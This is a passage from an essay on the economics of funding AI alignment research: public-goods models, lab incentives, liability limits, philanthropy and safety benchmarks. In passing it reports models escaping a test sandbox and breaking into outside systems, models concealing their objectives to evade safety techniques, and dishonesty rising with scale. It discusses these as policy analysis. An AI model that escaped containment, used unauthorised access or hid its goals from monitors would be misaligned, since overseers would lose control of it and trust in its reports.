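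Another dollar from a party now raises its shared benefit by 1/√G and its private benefit by 5r/√(5g), which is 5r/√G when the gifts are equal. The party stops giving when these add up to one dollar, at √G = 1 + 5r. The social optimum includes the shared benefit to all five parties, so 5/√G + 5r/√G = 1, and √G = 5 + 5r.

| Private benefit relative to shared benefit (r) | Voluntary total | Optimal total | Voluntary as share of optimal | Net gain of all five, voluntary | Net gain of all five, optimal |
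|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 25 | 4% | 9 | 25 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 36 | 11% | 20 | 36 |
| 1 | 36 | 100 | 36% | 84 | 100 |
| 3 | 256 | 400 | 64% | 384 | 400 |

Adding a private benefit as large as the shared one raises spending from 4% of the optimum to 36%, and the parties get 84% of the possible net gain. If the private benefit is three times the shared one, they get 96%. On these figures, someone who thinks alignment mostly pays for itself could reasonably regard the remaining shortfall as a minor problem.

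The absolute loss doesn't shrink, though. In every row the parties miss out on a net gain of 16, and the gap in spending grows from 24 to 144. The private return makes research more attractive to each party without making any of them count the benefit to the other four. (The loss stays at exactly 16 because of the square roots. Other curves would give other figures.)

The formula also assumes that the same dollar buys both benefits. Suppose instead that each party can buy them separately, with r still at 1. Each of the five would spend 5 on research that helps only its own products, for a total of 25. Together they would spend 1 on shared research, as in the original example. The optimum would be 25 on each kind of research. An outsider who added up everything the parties called safety research would count 26 out of an ideal 50 and think the gap modest, although shared research had only 4%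 of its optimal funding.

### What customers notice

How much the profit motive helps depends on how often research that helps companies sell products also prevents failures that would hurt everyone else. Customers soon notice when a coding assistant ignores an instruction or reports that a failed test passed, and they can switch to a competitor. A lab that reduces such faults can expect more sales within months.

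Labs also respond to misbehaviour that reaches outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on offensive hacking skills escaped from their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error, for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. According to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026), the company began monitoring its riskiest work, which adds about 20% to the computing that this work uses, and said it would not bill customers for the monitoring. OpenAI also acted because an unreleased model had done so well in tests that the company could not rule out a critical level of cyber risk.

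Anthropic made a similar effort after finding that its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude, the company's AI, reviewed 9.2 million. The search found four incidents, all already known, and nothing else as serious. An earlier search of 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four. Anthropic discovered it while assembling records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, so outside scrutiny added to the company's own efforts.

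Other failures might appear only in much stronger systems. A model might behave well today because it is not yet capable enough to get away with misbehaving. Customers cannot distinguish it from a reliably well-behaved model, so a company with a method for telling the two apart would sell no more this year than a competitor without one. The benefit would come years later, possibly to a different company, and Nelson and Arrow expected firms to invest least under these conditions.

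Customers may even reward a lab for the wrong fix. If a model sometimes deceives its users, the lab can train it to be honest or accidentally train it to deceive them less obviously, and either will reduce complaints. According to Nolan, Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that the company may become less able to measure their alignment as a result. The commercial motive to fix faults depends on somebody detecting them, so it will weaken if models become better at hiding them.

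### Losses larger than the company

If an AI company had to pay damages for all the harm its models caused, it would have a financial reason to protect even people who never buy its products. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) explains why this incentive weakens when the harm is very large. A company can't pay more than it owns, so once a loss is big enough to bankrupt it, a bigger loss costs it nothing more. The company therefore takes less care than it would if it had to pay in full.

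In *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, Baker (2026) considers a hypothetical company with a market value of $800 billion, one of whose models could contribute to a disaster that does $5 trillion of damage. Baker assumes that the company would be bankrupt after losing $400 billion, because much of its market value is goodwill that would vanish in a crisis. If the disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance, the expected loss is $500 million to society but $40 million to the company.

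The company's incentive is therefore 8% of what it should be. Its spending doesn't fall as far, because the first precautions do the most good. In Baker's model, where roughly every $20 million of spending cuts the risk to a tenth, the company would spend $13.3 million, which is 38% of the $35.2 million society would want it to spend. That would leave the chance of disaster at about 1 in 46,000 instead of about 1 in 575,000. Baker invented the curve, so the dollar amounts mean little, but the example shows how a moderate gap in spending can leave a risk twelve times too high.

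The policy analyst Dean Ball argued that companies have little incentive to avoid catastrophic harms if doing so is costly today. Baker replied that this goes too far, since losing the whole company is a strong deterrent. That seems right for a disaster in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but the worse the disaster, the smaller the share of the harm this deterrent covers. The most Baker's company can lose is about 0.012% of the $3.4 quadrillion at which US agencies would value all American lives. If everyone died, there would also be no court to award damages. The company's owners and staff would die too, which gives them a personal reason to be careful, but a self-interested owner counts only a few of the lives at stake.

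Insurers could in principle make companies take the care that courts cannot compel, by charging reckless companies higher premiums. But Anthropic warned in its filing that a catastrophic incident might cost more than any single insurer, and possibly the whole industry, could pay, so even compulsory insurance would leave the largest losses uncovered.

### OpenAI's compute pledge

OpenAI once promised a large budget for research with no immediate customer. In July 2023 it set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. The company said it would give this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". (Compute means computing power, mostly time on specialised chips.)

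The team never received anything close to 20% of OpenAI's compute, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work who spoke to Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. Its allocation came out of the ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for more. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. A New Yorker investigation later put the team's share at 1% to 2% of the company's compute, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

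The pledge was too vague for anyone to say exactly when OpenAI broke it. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or a little at first and most of it at the end. The pledge also covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so even if the company had delivered all of it, that amount would have become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI acquired more chips.

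The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. But Jan Leike, who had led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly when he resigned that the team had sometimes struggled for compute and that safety had lost out to "shiny products". The sources disagreed about the cause. Five said the problems grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman returned. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. If internal politics caused the shortage, it is weaker evidence about what profit-seeking companies generally do.

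Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike by describing an approach that emphasized testing models then in development much more than theoretical work on making future ones safe. That may be good science, since researchers can learn a lot from systems that exist. This kind of safety research also helps a company release its next product. The monitoring of 2026 fits the same pattern. OpenAI had failed to deliver 20% of a fixed stock of compute for a danger that nobody had yet seen, but it accepted a 20% overhead on its riskiest work within weeks of a public breach.

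### What the labs disclose

Budgets would be better evidence than pledges, but the labs publish very little about them. Anthropic's IPO filing is unusually frank about danger, warning that model capabilities may advance "more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Mills reports $750 billion in computing commitments from the filing but gives no figure for safety research.

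A company that expected alignment research to pay for itself would have good reason to tell investors so. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing as treating alignment mostly as an ordinary product issue and playing down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. This is one critic's reading, and lawyers write such documents to limit liability. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to people other than investors. But a prospectus is written for investors, so it concentrates on the private side of an impure public good. Its limited coverage of the public side is therefore weak evidence about what the company spends on alignment.

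Counts of people and papers are a poor substitute for budget figures. Fortune (2024) named eight people who had left OpenAI after Sutskever and Leike, including the co-founder John Schulman, but departures are better evidence of discontent than of a company's budget. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had released since January 2022. They found few or no papers on three topics that they thought companies would have little reason to take up: deliberately creating misaligned models for study, the safety of many AI systems interacting, and designing systems to be safe from the outset.

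Their doubts about the first topic now look too pessimistic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases part of its argument on experience with training processes that the company designed adversarially, which seems to be work on that topic. Once a lab has to argue that its models are safe, research that no customer asked for can become useful to it. The example also shows why any list of neglected topics will soon be out of date.

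### Grants to outside researchers

Companies also give money to researchers they do not employ. The results are usually public, so the company gets little in return beyond goodwill, and the theory predicts that such gifts will be small. The known examples fit this prediction. OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project and the Frontier Model Forum's grants together total about $12.5 million, roughly a twentieth of what Coefficient recently directed to three research organisations.

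Some grants also benefit the company privately. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for Tinker, the company's service for adapting models. The credits probably cost the company less than their face value, and they introduce researchers to a product they may later pay to use. But the suggested topics go well beyond what customers would notice. They include whether models learn to interfere with the systems that monitor them, and whether training on one narrow harmful task can make a model misbehave much more widely.

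### Founders and corporate structure

The argument so far has left out labs' motives other than profit. Some founders say they started their companies because they feared what AI might do, and a few have given up some control over profits to make that claim credible. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can generally elect a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven founders will hold 50.1% of the vote on most other shareholder matters.

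These arrangements protect managers who want to spend on safety from shareholders who do not, though Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the public benefit status could lead some investors to discount the shares. The duty to balance interests also does not set a minimum budget for alignment research, and Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

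In the original five-party example, one party with such motives could greatly increase the total. If it valued the other four's benefits as much as its own, it would keep giving until 5/√G = 1, and so pay for the entire optimal total of 25. The other four would contribute nothing, because another dollar would be worth only 20 cents to each of them. They would each gain 10 and the generous party would lose 15, and a company competing with the other four might not survive that disadvantage. A party that gave the others' benefits a quarter of the weight of its own would still raise the total from 1 to 4.

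Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says his company has made sacrifices of this kind. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces and discusses his reply to the critic Nathan Calvin, in which Amodei listed measures he considered costly to the company and good for safety, including strict filters against biological weapons work, the delayed release of a model called Mythos, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and a contribution of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Calvin had cited $500 billion in computing deals and the company's retreat from earlier commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. Mowshowitz accepts that the measures were expensive, but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced the company to act.

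In most of Amodei's examples, the company gave up sales or accepted political risks, so they are better evidence of the motive than of a research budget. The exception is the stock, which would be worth $40 billion at the $800 billion valuation in Baker's example if the 5% refers to the whole company. That is far more than all the grants counted so far, although a public benefit fund can spend its money on many things besides alignment.

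The mission also gives the company a reason to spend on capability instead of alignment research. Amodei describes its strategy as a "race to the top", in which a responsible developer raises standards for the whole industry, and argues that this works much better if that developer is at the frontier. A founder who believes this can count the next dollar spent on capability as spending on safety. The more strongly a founder believes it, the less we can use their sincerity to predict how much alignment research the company will fund.

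### METR's review of the results

An outside assessment of Anthropic's models gives some idea of what commercial and mission-driven motives have achieved together. In its August 2026 risk report, the company argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said METR's best guess was the same. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

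The review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither. Examples the company had left out of the public version made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The private view predicts low risk, but why the risk is low matters for funding. If good alignment methods had made the models safe, there would be some reason to expect company budgets to keep them safe. Limited capabilities offer no such assurance, because frontier labs make their money by making models more capable. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early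 warning threshold for AI that automates research.

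## The case that a few large donors are enough

Where companies spend too little on alignment research, a few very rich donors might close the gap on their own. The economist Mancur Olson (1965) explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* why a group sometimes gets a public good even though most of its members free-ride. For example, a shipowner with half the boats in a harbour may find a lighthouse worth its full cost, and will then build it whether or not the fishermen contribute. Olson called a group privileged if at least one member wants the good enough to pay for it alone.

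### One enthusiast among five

Suppose that the five parties in the earlier example no longer value the research equally. A party with valuation a ends up with

w − g + 2a√G.

In the original example, a was 1 for everyone. Now one party, the enthusiast, has a = 3 and the other four have a = 0.5. The valuations still add up to 5, so the optimum is still 25.

Another dollar is worth a/√G to a party. The enthusiast keeps giving until 3/√G falls to 1, at G = 9. At that point another dollar is worth only about 17 cents to each of the others, so they give nothing. The enthusiast pays 9 and receives a benefit of 18, for a net gain of 9. The other four gain 3 each without paying.

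| Largest valuation (all five add up to 5) | Voluntary total | Share of the optimum | Net gain of all five, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all equal) | 1 | 4% | 9 |
| 3 | 9 | 36% | 21 |
| 4 | 16 | 64% | 24 |
| 4.5 | 20.25 | 81% | 24.75 |

The voluntary total is the square of the largest valuation, so it reaches the optimum of 25 only if the other four parties don't care about the research at all. As Mancur Olson expected, the largest members carry more than their share of the cost, and the group still gets less than the best amount. But the loss can be small. If the largest valuation is 4, the group spends 64% of the optimum and gets 96% of the possible net gain.

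These parties are all selfish, unlike philanthropists. A party that valued the other four's benefits as much as its own would pay for the full 25, as the example of the generous company showed. Such a donor is limited by how much money it has and by the other good causes that compete for it. In the formula, a party's wealth w has no effect on how much it gives, provided it can afford the gift. In practice, a billionaire gives up very little by donating a million dollars, so a rich altruist will pay for research that an equally committed schoolteacher cannot. A rise in altruists' wealth can therefore move the total towards the optimum even if nobody becomes more generous.

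Philanthropy for AI safety already looks something like a privileged group, since Coefficient Giving expects to supply about 60% of the 2026 total. But the smaller funders are still giving, whereas selfish parties in the example would stop.

### When one good effort is enough

How much a single donor can do also depends on how separate contributions combine. Jack Hirshleifer's *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983) distinguishes three cases. Contributions may add up, as the five-party example assumes. In other cases only the best one counts, as when several batteries fire at one incoming missile and a single hit is enough. It can also be that only the worst one counts, as on an island where each landowner builds a stretch of sea wall and the sea comes in at the lowest point.

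Each case gives a different result for the enthusiast and the other four parties.

| What determines the benefit | Voluntary result | Optimum |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of all contributions | 9, all from the enthusiast | 25 in total |
| The largest contribution | 9, all from the enthusiast | 25, all from one party |
| The smallest contribution | At most 0.25 from each party | 1 from each party |

If only the largest contribution counts, concentrating the funding helps. Five donors who each put 5 into a separate effort get the benefit of 5, while one donor who puts 25 into a single effort gets the benefit of 25.

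The enthusiast is nearly powerless if only the smallest contribution counts. The others each stop at 0.25, and anything the enthusiast spends beyond that on its own stretch of wall is wasted. The enthusiast could pay to raise everybody's wall, but then each extra unit of height would cost it 5 instead of 1. Even if the others kept up their own spending, the enthusiast would raise the wall no higher than 0.36. Five parties who valued the wall equally could settle on the optimum of 1 each, so the shortfall here comes from the unequal valuations.

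A published alignment method is closest to the kind of public good whose benefit depends on the best single effort. If one team finds a reliable test for deception, every lab can copy it, and the second-best test adds little. So a donor who funds one excellent team may have done enough. But before the discovery, nobody knows which team will succeed, and each team builds on the others' papers. The search therefore depends partly on the total of all contributions, and several independent attempts may be worth funding.

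Large donors have a much better chance of supplying enough alignment research than of getting every lab to use it. If one lab's misaligned model could do serious harm everywhere, everyone's safety depends on the least careful lab, and a donor cannot make that lab use a method. Adoption does not fit Hirshleifer's worst case perfectly, because a lab with weak models can do less damage than one at the frontier. When a method is published for free, labs don't have to pay to invent it, but they still have to pay to run it. OpenAI's monitoring, for example, adds 20% to the computing for its riskiest work.

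### The new fortunes

Donors have become much richer in a short time. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, valuing the company at a record $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, a promise worth $112 billion at the listing price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). That is about 70 times what philanthropists and governments together committed to AI safety in 2026. The company has also promised 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the same valuation, to a new Public Benefit Fund.

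The OpenAI Foundation is larger still. At the end of 2025, its interest in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion, with $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). That made it the richest charity in the United States, ahead of the Gates Foundation.

Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American giving, which he compared to four or five Gates Foundations. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, notes that this is a modelled projection that depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. Nan Ransohoff, who leads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe, has an estimate that starts at $37 billion a year. The two estimates are close, but both depend on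 how investors value the same few companies.

The $40 billion also covers every cause, not only AI safety. If 4% of it went to AI safety, the field would receive an extra $1.6 billion a year, enough to double its 2026 funding. At 0.5%, the extra would be $200 million, less than Coefficient alone recently directed to three research organisations.

### Pledged, available and granted

The pledges by Anthropic's founders will fund research only after someone sells shares, chooses recipients and sends the money, and that process is at an early stage. Anthropic's share filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, and does not specify when the money will be given or to whom, according to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually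 managed to empty the safe", though he expects the sense of danger around AI to make these donors act more urgently.

The Public Benefit Fund may not be meant for alignment research. ABC News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (2026) reports that when Anthropic announced the fund in October, the plan still needed stockholders' approval, and the company had said little about who would run the fund or benefit from it. Anthropic gave the example of helping workers who lose out to AI. Bradley Olson of Axios reports that the company intends to keep its AI safety research inside the business and wants the fund to make other kinds of giving possible.

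Anthropic's 5,300 employees are a third source. The company matches their gifts of stock with shares of its own, and about half of them take part. Many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Their interests also vary. In July, a podcast prompted $40 million in gifts for animals on factory farms, and *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million* (Fore, 2026) credits the money to people who work in AI. The US Treasury Secretary has said that at least one Anthropic founder will donate to a government savings programme for children.

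The OpenAI Foundation has begun to spend, though slowly for its size. In 2025 it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, or 0.025% of its assets. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of New York Times reporting, adds that in the most recent eight months of 2026 the foundation approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million.

Most of the $1 billion is not for safety. The OpenAI Foundation lists three programmes, on the life sciences, AI resilience, and civil society. The resilience programme includes the $130 million counted earlier, which would be 13% of the approved total even if all of it went to model safety. By comparison, *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) announces $50 million for 163 local nonprofits, and *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes more than $125 million for scientific datasets.

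Mahajan and Trefethen justify the health grants with the theory of public goods. They write that some datasets of great public value may never exist because no single institution has enough incentive or capacity to pay for them. The same reasoning applies to alignment research, so unfamiliarity with the argument doesn't explain the foundation's modest safety spending. That spending may change because Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, joined the foundation's board in September 2026.

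| Source | Pledged or held | Available to spend | Known grants for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | $112 billion | No timetable | No published total |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $75 billion | Rules not yet published in October 2026 | None announced in October 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion at the end of 2025 | $1 billion approved in eight months | Part of $130 million |
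| Coefficient Giving | Not a fixed sum | Over $1 billion expected for 2026 | Most of that amount |

The funder in the last row has the smallest headline figure but has given by far the most to this field. People who say that money is no longer scarce are usually thinking of the funders in the first three rows.

### What else could be scarce

Several shortages could slow the spending of money that donors already have, and the best documented is a shortage of people to choose grants. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* reports that Coefficient's grantmakers routinely say staff time limits how much they give, and that other large funders say the same. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, estimates there that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. Without that hire, the money would usually stay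 unspent for another year.

Giving away an extra $5 billion a year would take roughly 50 to 170 new grantmakers at Muehlhauser's rates. That is a lot of hiring for a small profession with no standard training, but it would cost little compared with the grants themselves. At $500,000 a year each (an invented figure), 170 grantmakers would cost $85 million a year, less than 2% of what they gave away.

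Funders can also lose projects by deciding slowly. Coefficient's Catherine Brewer describes two researchers who were leaving a major lab and had other offers. A quick grant let them start an organisation, and Brewer thinks a slower one would probably have come too late.

80,000 Hours had reason to stress the shortage, because it gives careers advice, gets most of its funding from Coefficient and was encouraging readers to become grantmakers. But an admission that good grants are waiting does not make Coefficient look good. People outside this field also find grantmaking difficult. Kumar Garg, whose charity Renaissance Philanthropy administers the Alignment Project's money, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

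A shortage of researchers and good projects would be more serious, because hiring grantmakers would not fix it. Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants when Coefficient was still called Open Philanthropy, blamed limited staff for the slow pace of its giving. But he added that his team had looked for the opportunities it was missing and was surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to start. This evidence is a few years old, and programmes that train researchers have grown since.

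Established groups can absorb money only as fast as they can hire. After raising over $30 million in 2025, FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 in a year, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. That is fast for a research group, but it adds only about 15 people. Donors who want to move faster can recruit from companies instead. 80,000 Hours mentions a grantmaker who travelled abroad to persuade a researcher to leave a corporate job for a safety organisation. If that researcher already worked on safety, the field gained less than the new employer did.

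Philanthropists can rent chips, so the main obstacle to getting computing power is the price of working at the labs' scale. Anthropic has committed $750 billion to computing over several years, nearly 500 times what all donors and governments committed to AI safety in 2026. The new fortunes could narrow that gap, and a small model is good enough for many experiments.

Donors cannot buy access to a lab's unreleased models unless they also control the company. Redwood Research, a Coefficient grantee, was one of two outside groups that investigated the July escape of OpenAI's models, and it could do so because OpenAI invited it. METR needed Anthropic's permission to read the internal risk report it reviewed. Outsiders can study models that anyone may download, but a company decides who examines its newest system before release.

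Samuelson's standard measures the research people do, not the money set aside for it, so none of these shortages would mean that alignment research has enough funding. If worthwhile projects wait because nobody has time to read the proposals, there is still less research than the optimum, though more donations may not help for a year or two. Money can also ease some of the shortages. Funders can pay grantmakers more, train researchers, or make a few very large grants that each need only one decision, such as Coefficient's $160 million for Resolution.

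### Fortunes that depend on AI companies

The large-donor case relies on fortunes that rise and fall with AI share prices. Sataua valued the founders' pledge at $79 billion in October, using the latest private share price. Less than four weeks later, the pledge was worth $112 billion at the listing price, and a bad quarter could reverse that gain as quickly. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is coming to depend on the market value of the companies being scrutinized.

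A fall in prices would not by itself leave alignment research without money. If Anthropic's shares lost half their value, the founders' pledge would still be worth $56 billion, or 35 years of AI safety funding at the 2026 rate. The danger is greater for organisations that hire on the strength of one donor's promises. The collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange in 2022 abruptly ended a charitable fund that had promised money to AI safety groups. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare charity, told Pollard that effective altruists have since learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the causes where a donation does the most good.)

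How much a crash would matter depends on its cause. If AI progress stalled, share prices and the need for alignment research could fall together, so losing funding would do less harm. If prices fell because a model caused a serious accident, or because lenders lost confidence while the models kept improving, donors would have less to give when the research was most valuable.

Dependence on these shares also creates a conflict of interest. Dustin Moskovitz, who with Cari Tuna is Coefficient's main donor, was an early investor in Anthropic. Coefficient funds Redwood, which investigated a failure at OpenAI, Anthropic's chief competitor. A critical report about OpenAI could in principle benefit the donors' investment in Anthropic. Nothing suggests that this influenced Redwood's work, but the conflict could make its evaluations harder for others to trust, and therefore less useful.

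Moskovitz and Tuna have taken a step to reduce the problem. A spokesperson said they moved their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. This removes the private gain, but the nonprofit still has more to give away when Anthropic does well. They have not named the nonprofit, so outsiders cannot tell whether the shares pay for AI safety grants.

The conflict is clearest at the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints OpenAI's board, holds nearly all its wealth in OpenAI and gives grants for model safety. A grantee who found a dangerous flaw in OpenAI's models might reduce the value of the foundation's endowment. But the foundation's control over OpenAI could be useful, because a foundation that governs a lab can insist that the lab adopt its grantees' findings, which an ordinary donor cannot do. Anthropic's founders will be in a similar position. Sataua calculates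 that each could give away 98% of their main shareholding and still help decide how the founders' controlling vote is cast.

A mix of funders offers some protection. FAR.AI says its varied support helps it stay independent while it works with frontier labs. But the labs' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, backs one of FAR.AI's main supporters, the AI Safety Fund. Funders whose money comes from elsewhere, such as governments, offer more protection than another donor with the same shares.

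### A few people's priorities

A field with one dominant funder tends to study what that funder finds convincing. Many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, which favours causes such as AI safety and global health, according to AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). Much less of the new money would probably go to alignment without that influence. But people in the same movement may also make the same mistakes about which research matters. Phil Buchanan of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, discussing Anthropic's fund with ABC News, warned against the "arrogance" of earlier technology donors who assumed that business skill would make them wise philanthropists.

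A single donor's limits can leave good projects without support, such as those that Coefficient Giving rated highly but its main funder declined to fund. Researchers whose ideas do not appeal to the largest funder have fewer places to apply than the total amount of funding would suggest.

80,000 Hours argues that philanthropy is not an efficient market, so one more person with independent judgement can find promising work that everyone else missed. It also warns that a neglected proposal may have been neglected for good reason. Berger said in July that Coefficient might grow a lot, but that there is "a great deal of room for other organizations and approaches". He did not expect Coefficient to be overwhelmingly dominant.

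His forecast is plausible for philanthropy as a whole, where $40 billion a year would be far more than Coefficient's budget. It is less certain for alignment research, where few of the new donors have experience. Many may take advice from people who already know the field, most of whom work for Coefficient or depend on its grants. The number of donors could then grow much faster than the number of independent opinions about what to fund.

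## The case that more funding would not make AI safer

Public-goods theory treats underfunding as a loss because it assumes that more of the good makes people better off. A second lighthouse may waste money, but it doesn't put ships in danger. Some critics think alignment research, by contrast, may speed up AI development, encourage labs to take more risk, or slow down only the companies that were already careful. If so, donors could close the funding gap without reducing the danger.

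### Alignment research that improves the product

The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind InstructGPT and ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), forty contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's attempts. A second model learned to predict their rankings, and its predictions served as the reward in further training. On tasks that called for answers drawn only from a supplied text, the rate of invented information fell from 41% for the original GPT-3 to 21% for InstructGPT.

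A model that makes up less information is both safer and easier to sell. InstructGPT's scores on standard language tests fell somewhat, a drop known as an alignment tax, but a change to the training recovered much of the loss. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), Anthropic's larger models improved on nearly all standard tests after training on human feedback.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended the work he did on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. He argued that safety researchers are few and are not trying to accelerate AI, so their accidental contribution to capability should be a small part of the total. He also thought that others would have developed RLHF or something equally good. A critic in the comments replied that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had led to about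 $10 billion of extra investment in AI and gave RLHF most of the credit.

Christiano and the critic disagreed less than it first seemed. Christiano accepted that $10 billion was plausible if total AI investment was $200 billion to $500 billion, as the critic estimated, and guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. The critic guessed eight to sixteen weeks and attributed at least half of that to RLHF, which would make RLHF responsible for at least four to eight weeks. Neither guess is based on measurement. One way to value the lost time is by the safety work that funders would have supported in it, and at the 2026 rate they commit $120 million to $250 million to AI safety in four to eight weeks. That is a serious cost for one line of research, though a method that makes models follow instructions could be worth it.

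Another commenter argued that the alignment researchers' work on RLHF made no difference if companies would have developed it anyway, and did harm if they would not have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner has good and bad effects, and that one has to compare their sizes.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) looked for a similar overlap in the tests researchers use to measure safety. It gave 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, then checked whether the safety tests ranked the models in the same order. A correlation of 100% would mean identical rankings. The safety tests are all scored so that higher means safer.

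| What the safety test measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Giving good answers in conversation (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Answering hard science questions, for research on oversight | 77.7% |
| Winning users' votes against another chatbot (Chatbot Arena) | 62.1% |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts that bypass safeguards) written by people | −31.4% |
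| Not repeating the user's preferred answer (sycophancy) | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so most of the safety tests in the upper half of the table are hard to distinguish from capability tests. Around half of the safety tests had this problem. A lab could raise its scores on them by training a bigger model and call the result progress on safety. Ren and colleagues add that researchers applying for grants have a similar incentive. A funder that doubles its safety budget may therefore attract some capability research presented as safety research.

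But the correlations show only that more capable models score better on certain tests, not that alignment research makes models more capable. The higher scores suggest that some of the research is redundant, because bigger models would have solved the problem anyway. The problems in the last three rows grew worse as models improved, which suggests that research on them is not redundant.

Later tests have mostly found that safety and capability are separable. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) asked models neutral questions to learn what they believed, then pressured them to say something else. Across 27 models, factual accuracy tended to rise with training compute (a correlation of 87.3%), while honesty tended to fall (−59.9%). *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models are inclined to use dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety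 and general capability.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured models' knowledge with two standard tests. Among models from 2024 and 2025, those with more knowledge tended to do better at customer-service tasks (a correlation of +0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). Adding newer models, for a total of 40, weakened the negative correlation to −0.16. The samples are small and the correlations changed with the choice of models, but the results give little reason to expect that scale alone will make models safe.

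### Driving faster in safer cars

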